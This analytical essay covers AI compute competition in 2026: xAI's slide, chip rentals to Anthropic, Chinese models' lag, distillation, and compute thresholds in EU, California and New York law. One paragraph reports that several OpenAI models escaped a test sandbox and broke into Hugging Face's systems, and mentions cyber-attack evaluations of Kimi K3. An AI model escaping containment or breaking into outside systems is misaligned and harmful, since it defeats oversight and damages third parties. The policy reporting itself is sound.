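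**Staff and priorities.** Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. It is hard to tell whether the departures slowed the company down or happened because it was already losing. The remaining staff worked on a wide range of projects. One team built animated companions for users to talk to, which SpaceX shut down in September. Another, run jointly with the carmaker Tesla, had Grok play video games as a step towards an AI office worker. SpaceX has since moved engineers from that project to Grok's core model and coding, and in November it disbanded a 60-person team working on images and video.

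**Data.** xAI had plenty of text, including some 350 million posts a day from Musk's social network X and from Grok, but much less of the data that coding models learn from. SpaceX says in its prospectus that Cursor's records of what programmers ask for, how they revise the results and how they design software should improve Grok's training. Musk later wrote, in a post reproduced by Backlist, that a new base model had finished training with "a lot of Cursor data" added. This explanation fits the idea that SpaceX had weaker methods, and it identifies the weakness as a shortage of coding data.

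Cursor's price is some evidence for the last explanation. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, according to techyes' *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*. SpaceX could have paid for more than 100 such runs with the $60 billion in shares it gave for Cursor. The comparison is loose because SpaceX got a business and a staff as well as data. But SpaceX would have had little reason to buy Cursor if it had believed that more compute would be enough to catch up.

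### Meta's two attempts

Meta is another rich company that fell behind despite having plenty of chips. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and came close to GPT-4o on many tests. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4o took the same amount of compute to train, so Meta may not have needed much extra.

The next generation, Llama 4, went badly. When Meta released the first models in April 2025, it advertised a high Chatbot Arena ranking from a specially tuned version. The version the public could download ranked far lower. Meta also postponed the largest model, Behemoth. Meta had more chips than it did for Llama 3.1, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to explain these problems.

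Meta then spent heavily on people. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It also offered individual researchers very large pay packages. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was competitive with the leading models on many tests, though not ahead overall. Meta said it could now reach the level of Llama 4 Maverick, one of its 2025 models, with less than a tenth of the compute.

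If that is right, new staff and a rebuilt training process did as much for Meta as a tenfold increase in compute, at least at that level of capability. That still did not put Meta in the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Meta, too, was in talks to rent computing power to Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years.

### Chips in the leader's hands

A developer with better methods can usually get more out of a chip, and so can afford to pay more for it. Suppose the leader's methods have a compute-equivalent gain of five over the laggard's, and both could earn the same amount from each unit of effective compute. The leader could then pay up to five times what the laggard would earn by using the chip itself. At any rent between those two amounts, both make more money if the laggard rents the chip to the leader.

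The actual prices support this. Under the terms filed by June, Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or roughly $3,850 a month per chip. Google agreed to pay about $8,400 a month per chip for some 110,000, perhaps because its chips are newer. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate from May that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, or at most $83 million a month. At Anthropic's rate, SpaceX could earn that much by renting out about 22,000 chips, less than 7% of those it had promised Anthropic.

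Better methods only partly explain this difference. Anthropic had far more paying customers than it could serve, and Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) describes a severe shortage of compute. A laggard with an equally good model but few users might also do better by renting out its compute. Google, which has large data centres of its own, called its contract a short-term way to get "bridge capacity" for business customers.

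A laggard that rents out its chips also strengthens the company it is trying to catch. Anthropic can use the capacity to train its next model or to serve customers, whose payments help fund that model. That gave SpaceX a reason to refuse, and Musk did for a while. But SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and had to show investors a profit, which a Grok model that might catch up in a year or two could not provide. The arrangement also costs the leader money. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's costlier short-term compute at $5.0 billion in a single quarter.

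Either side can cancel the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Musk has said that SpaceX asked for the short term. If his engineers find better methods, SpaceX could have some of the chips back by early April 2027, but it would lose part of the $3.1 billion it receives in rent each month. Less than two months of the full rent exceeds everything SpaceX spent on AI research and development in 2025.

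## Chinese and open-weight developers, who follow with less compute

SpaceX fell behind despite having more computing power than it could use. China's leading AI developers have far less compute than their American rivals, and the United States restricts their access to advanced chips, yet their best models have stayed only months behind. The best-known of these developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (which now calls itself Z.ai and makes the GLM models). All three have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so figures for Chinese models and for open-weight models mostly describe the same companies.

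### A tenfold gap in compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more. The investment gap is also wide, though its size is less certain. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025 and China's main cloud providers less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion.

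Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It reached that size in August 2026, two years after a Google site held the world record with about the same amount. Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. At that pace, the largest site would have passed a million H100-equivalents by autumn 2026, and Horinger would have roughly 7% of its capacity.

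Z.ai may soon have a larger site than Horinger, whose chips draw 170 megawatts. The company has built a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. But the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

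The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for single training runs, along with each model's score on the organisation's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
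| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Less than seven months after Grok 4's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched it with about 86 times less training compute. But Grok 4 is a poor basis for comparison, because xAI seems to have used far more compute than a developer with better methods would have needed. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 and used about 11 times less training compute. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

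### How many months behind

Every model that led Epoch AI's index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

Open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months from January to May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This rule counts a small lead as a tie, which probably makes the lag look shorter. The average gap in score was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

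Government testers have found lags in the same range. In spring 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, released in June, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. According to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), Britain's AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity skills in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

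In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Bloomberg Intelligence had put it at 6% in June and at 10% to 15% on average over the preceding year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages are hard to convert into months of lag, because the last few points on a benchmark can take longer to gain than the first fifty. In late November, however, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the lag could grow to as much as nine months as the United States tightened its restrictions.

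### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags given so far in months are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes the two in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Suppose the follower is G points behind, the leader has been gaining L points a year and the follower will gain F points a year. The leader was at the follower's present level G/L years ago, which is the backward-looking lag. The follower will reach the leader's present level in G/F years, which is the forward-looking lag. If the gap is 8 points and the leader has been gaining 14 a year, the backward-looking lag is 6.9 months. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, the forward-looking lag is 9.6 months, and by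 then the leader, at the same pace, will have gained another 11 points.

scaling01 calculated a preliminary index score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship of July 2026. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, so K3's backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored about 161 by a rough conversion from Anthropic's own index. If Moonshot stays on its trend, it will reach that score in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic's announcement. On the trend for Chinese models as a whole, the date is March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. These dates are about five to eight months after K3's release.

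These forecasts extend trends based on a handful of models. Release dates can also understate a lead. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the company announced it.

Even the longer of these lags is fairly short for a tenfold shortage of compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a middling estimate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about 12 months. The lag should be about 25 months at the lowest published rate, threefold a year, and about seven months at the highest, sixtyfold a year. So either the fastest estimates are roughly right, or Chinese developers are unusually efficient even for followers, or their benchmark scores overstate what their models can do.

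### Following cheaply

A follower saves a lot of research by knowing what has already worked. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

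Leaders can also copy from followers, especially when the followers publish their methods. Hiring spreads knowledge in both directions, but the leaders can pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even a developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it.

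Chinese developers have also produced efficient designs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters divided among 896 "experts", and it uses only 16 of them for each token. Moonshot says that this design, a new form of attention and better training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* traces the new attention method to academic work from late 2024. A 2.5-fold gain would reduce a tenfold compute gap only to fourfold, and the benefit would last only until the leaders adopted something similar.

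Having few customers also helps, because a developer can use more of its chips for training. K3's popularity reduced this advantage for Moonshot, which had to pause new subscriptions.

A developer can also raise its benchmark scores without making its model much better in general. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can build many reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are what we would expect if Z.ai had done something like this.

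| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The mathematics and science scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models. On software, GLM-5.2 was 6 to 14 points behind on the public test and 19 to 38 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. No developer could have trained for PortBench, but it may also be harder, so the wider gap does not prove that Z.ai tuned GLM-5.2 to the public test.

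### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is the most disputed of these shortcuts. The developers of DistilBERT, an early example, had the stronger model's parameters, so they could train the small model to imitate the probability that the stronger one gave to every possible word. A company that distils a closed model usually sees only the text it writes, and works roughly like this:

1. It collects questions or tasks that need the skill it wants, such as fixing software.
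2. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It discards answers that fail a test or that a grading model scores poorly.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token.
5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning.

The teacher model has to answer each question only once, because the developer can reuse the answer. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

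A student model can perform much worse than its teacher if it is much smaller. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, scored 79.8% on AIME competition problems. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Reasoning well across many kinds of task seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which the student's developer must run itself.

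In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) counts over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US congressional committee, according to Just Security.

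Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected little more than one billion. Distilling R1 takes around four billion tokens, so these exchanges alone probably explain little of DeepSeek's progress. But Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and a grade can be valuable even though it contains very few tokens.

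Distillation is not illegal, as AsiaOne notes, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. When US officials raised distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

### Kimi K3 on wider tests

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a follower seeming to catch up. When Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 came first in Arena's front-end coding ranking, where people compare web pages made by different models. It scored 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026). On the usual Elo scale, that lead means K3 would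 win about 57% of comparisons between the two. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that the gap had closed to something like weeks, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, hardly any tested serious mathematics, and none tested cybersecurity or work with very long texts.

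K3 did worse on tests that Moonshot had not chosen. On FrontierMath, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the strongest American models in two kinds of attack. The first kind was tested with 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. The second was a simulated 32-step network attack that AISI also uses in its studies of token budgets. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

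The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. By scaling01's calculation, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to coding and agent tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader index. Everyday use seems to favour the American models. Cloutier and colleagues thought K3 might outscore Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they and their coworkers at the research company SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

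The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity. If American models refuse to write attacks, a follower trained on their outputs would have few examples to copy. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cybersecurity (about four months) than overall (about six months).

### Skill or borrowing

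Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects takes Moonshot's K3 as evidence of skill. He puts the gap at three to five months and thinks that copying from American models contributed fairly little. He ranked K3 above the best models from Google and Meta, which would be hard to explain if compute decided everything, since both companies have far more money and chips than Moonshot. Lambert credits Moonshot's research culture and execution, and thinks K3 makes an outright Chinese lead more plausible. He also grants that catching up takes fewer resources than inventing the next big advance. This weakens any claim that compute matters less than people think, because the leaders had already used the compute needed to find out what works.

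Others think the followers depend on those leaders. Anthropic says the progress of the companies it accused depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, and described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

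Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the accusations. It argues that most cheap ways to improve models help rich developers about as much as poor ones, and that many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute. Cloutier and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. They divide the development of language models into three eras, each started by a closed American developer, and find that open-weight developers took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and five to six in the current era of agents.

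The events of November 2026 could help settle the dispute. A US rule limiting Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, and American developers have become better at blocking distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, that month, but the release was delayed. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

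If the lag stays near five months through 2027 even as followers lose access to chips and to stronger models' answers, the case for skill will be much stronger. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because either loss could cause it. Comparing companies could help separate the two. Losing stronger models' answers is the likelier cause if Z.ai falls back even with its new data centre in full use, while a shortage of compute is likelier if only developers without their own chips fall back. Better still, a developer could run a controlled experiment by training the same model twice with equal compute, once with a stronger model's answers and once without, and comparing the results on unpublished tests. It would also be informative if a developer with little compute were the first to produce a new kind of capability, as OpenAI was the first to produce reasoning models.

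On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times that size. Unpublished tests such as PortBench could show whether that is true, but a good result would not show how much the underlying model had learned from American models before the safeguards improved.

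## Compute thresholds in law, and models that fall below them

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 in January 2026 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is below the compute thresholds in European, Californian and New York law. Legislators set these thresholds assuming that the most capable models would come from the largest training runs. That assumption weakens when some developers need a tenth of the compute that others do to reach the same capability.

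### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The total covers compute used before release to make the model more capable. The Act's recitals name pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by a model).

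The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because it has many users or does well on tests.

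California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. A company that pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model.

Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

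The bill originally covered more developers and models. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators met opponents' concerns by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They instead told the state's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year from 2027. Legislators also acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from small companies or from behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law.

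New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 also required the training compute to have cost over $100 million, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act close to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue test. The Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

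The table applies the three laws to two training runs, counting all stages of training.

| Law | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Systemic risk, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, with the main duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |

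The main duties in California's law apply only to frontier models, so they don't cover the smaller model even if its developer earns billions and has trained larger models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took considerably less.

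IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point on X. He said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

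McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds. He admits he cannot see other companies' figures, and a reputation for efficiency is useful to Anthropic while it is selling shares. But the proposal would add to Anthropic's duties, which makes the disclosure more believable.

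Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish gave a figure for any particular model, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, addressed this in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. Several earlier versions of Opus would then be among the models below the threshold. The original post adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, as California's count does.

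Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they fall below the threshold, his guess was at least three times too high. Part of the error may come from the number format. He had assumed 8-bit calculations, and a chip can usually do only half as many 16-bit calculations in the same time. California's threshold counts both kinds equally, so two developers that use the same chips for the same number of days could report totals that differ by a factor of two, depending on the number format.

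McCandlish also pointed to a 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. McCandlish blames the compute threshold, but a lower one might not have been enough, because the law treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

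*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, called the gap a mistake. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack.

### Efficient leaders and wasteful laggards

A compute threshold does not account for differences in how good developers' methods are. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with published methods. A leader whose methods have a compute-equivalent gain of five can reach it with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold. A laggard that uses the published methods and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is above the threshold and has to comply, although its model lacks the capability.

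Epoch AI's estimates suggest that real models follow much the same pattern. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would count as a frontier model in California. GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10²⁵, would not, although it scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. The European threshold covers both, but it also covers Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵), an open-weight model from 2024 that is far weaker than Kimi K2.5. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but the true figures for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 would have to be about 50% higher than the estimates to move either model across a threshold.

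Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than covering a mediocre one. Based on Grok 4's cost, a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $200 million. A lagging developer that can afford this can also afford to write safety reports about a mediocre model.

New methods can also reduce the compute needed for an existing capability to below a legal threshold. Nesov gives a hypothetical example in which Anthropic trained Fable 5.0 with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods found since then have tripled the value of each operation. A developer with those methods could train an equally good model with 10²⁶ FLOP, exactly California's limit. If the methods improved any further, the law would not cover the new model, even though it covered Fable 5.0.

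The computer scientist Sara Hooker raised this problem in 2024, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones, and to researchers' poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She favoured thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk. Her examples are old now, but Anthropic's disclosure supports her main point much more directly than anything public in 2024.

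### Capability added by inference

Early in 2025, attention turned to a different gap, which is that none of the three laws counts the compute a finished model uses to answer its users. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observed that lawmakers had assumed more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to longer reasoning at the time of use.

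Toby Ord's Forethought essay makes the fullest case that this could break training thresholds. As a rule of thumb, he counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference. By his rule, the extra inference is worth 2.8 tenfold increases in pretraining, which makes the model about as capable as one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That much training would exceed every threshold in the table, but the model's actual training compute is below them all.

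Ord accepts that many techniques stop helping long before compute has increased 100,000-fold. A GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of that increase. But he notes that OpenAI had already run its o3 model on 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau.

Counting inference compute toward the legal threshold would be awkward, because the same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. Ord considers a rule that covers all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus those above about 10²⁴ FLOP whose training lets them benefit from long reasoning. Almost every leading model now has such training, so in practice the rule would be close to a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

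The consequences of using more inference depend on its purpose. When serving users, a developer that uses 100 times more inference per task can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model on the same chips. Anyone who steals the model or downloads it legally must also pay for the inference, and this expense limits widespread misuse more than it limits a single attack.

Inference can also be used to train a model further. AlphaZero alternated between searching for better moves and training on the results, and a language model could do the same with long reasoning in place of search. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, shows how much this cycle can add in Go. Its final network had a rating of 3,055 without search, roughly that of a human professional, and an estimated 5,185 with search. If this worked for language models, the gain would become part of the model and improve every later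 answer.

This compute counts towards the European threshold. But Ord points out that the Act requires oversight only when a company deploys the model, so a company could make much stronger models for internal use without outsiders knowing. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newly published data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last is significantly more capable than Fable 5.2. California's requirement to assess internal use could apply to such models, but only if they took more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

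### MIRI's test of the inference argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement with much stricter limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³, and require approval and oversight for training above 10²². Both runs in the table would be illegal. A ban at that level would achieve little if developers could compensate by using more compute for inference, so Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument in a fellowship project at MIRI.

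Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, about 25 times more inference compute for each tenfold cut in training compute, is close to Ord's. At his rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need roughly 16,000 times the inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁷, against Ord's 10,000. They differ more on whether extra inference can make up for so large a cut in training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as models used more tokens, in every period he examined. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given amount of inference compute.

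Two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day make a cleaner comparison. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every inference budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on a test of tool use. Extra inference therefore seems to help a small model least on the harder tasks, which are probably the ones that matter most for safety.

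Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still workable but should allow for the capability that inference compute can add. If extra inference can raise capability as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, a law aimed at models with the capability of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run needs a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

His exchange rate is rough because he compared averages of the best models at each level of compute, and those models also differ in their methods. On most of his tests, newer models could use more tokens before their scores plateaued, and all ten models in AISI's security exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

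He was less reassured about inference used for training. The cost of running one large set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, so developers can generate good training examples more and more cheaply. This makes Ord's cycle easier to run but does not show that any company is running it.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler, whose 2024 paper Ord cites, defend a threshold as a first filter that picks out the few models worth closer examination.

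A great advantage of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before training begins. A developer that plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 150 trillion tokens can multiply those two numbers together, then by six, and know before buying any chips that the run will take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector can check the figure against the hardware. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would occupy 50,000 chips for about 52 days. Nobody has to agree on which capabilities are dangerous or design a test for them, and small developers can tell at once that the law does not apply to them.

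A filter needs to catch nearly all the dangerous models without covering thousands of harmless ones, but it doesn't need to rank models correctly. By that standard, Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence against a threshold at 10²⁶. It is weaker evidence against having any threshold, because both of the large runs in the table, and GPT-5, are above 10²⁵.

A compute threshold that is too high also undermines the purpose of a law like SB 53. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy, in which companies disclose how they manage those risks and the state can verify the disclosures. California will learn less if many of the year's most capable models are exempt.

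### Lower lines, tests and company size

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations is the simplest fix, but it could cover many start-ups. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, a run of that size costs about $10 million, which many of them can afford. The investor David Sacks made this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that used the lower threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

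According to McCandlish, Anthropic recommends limiting the rule to large developers, which would answer much of this. Safety advocates attacked the leaked draft for a different reason. They said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

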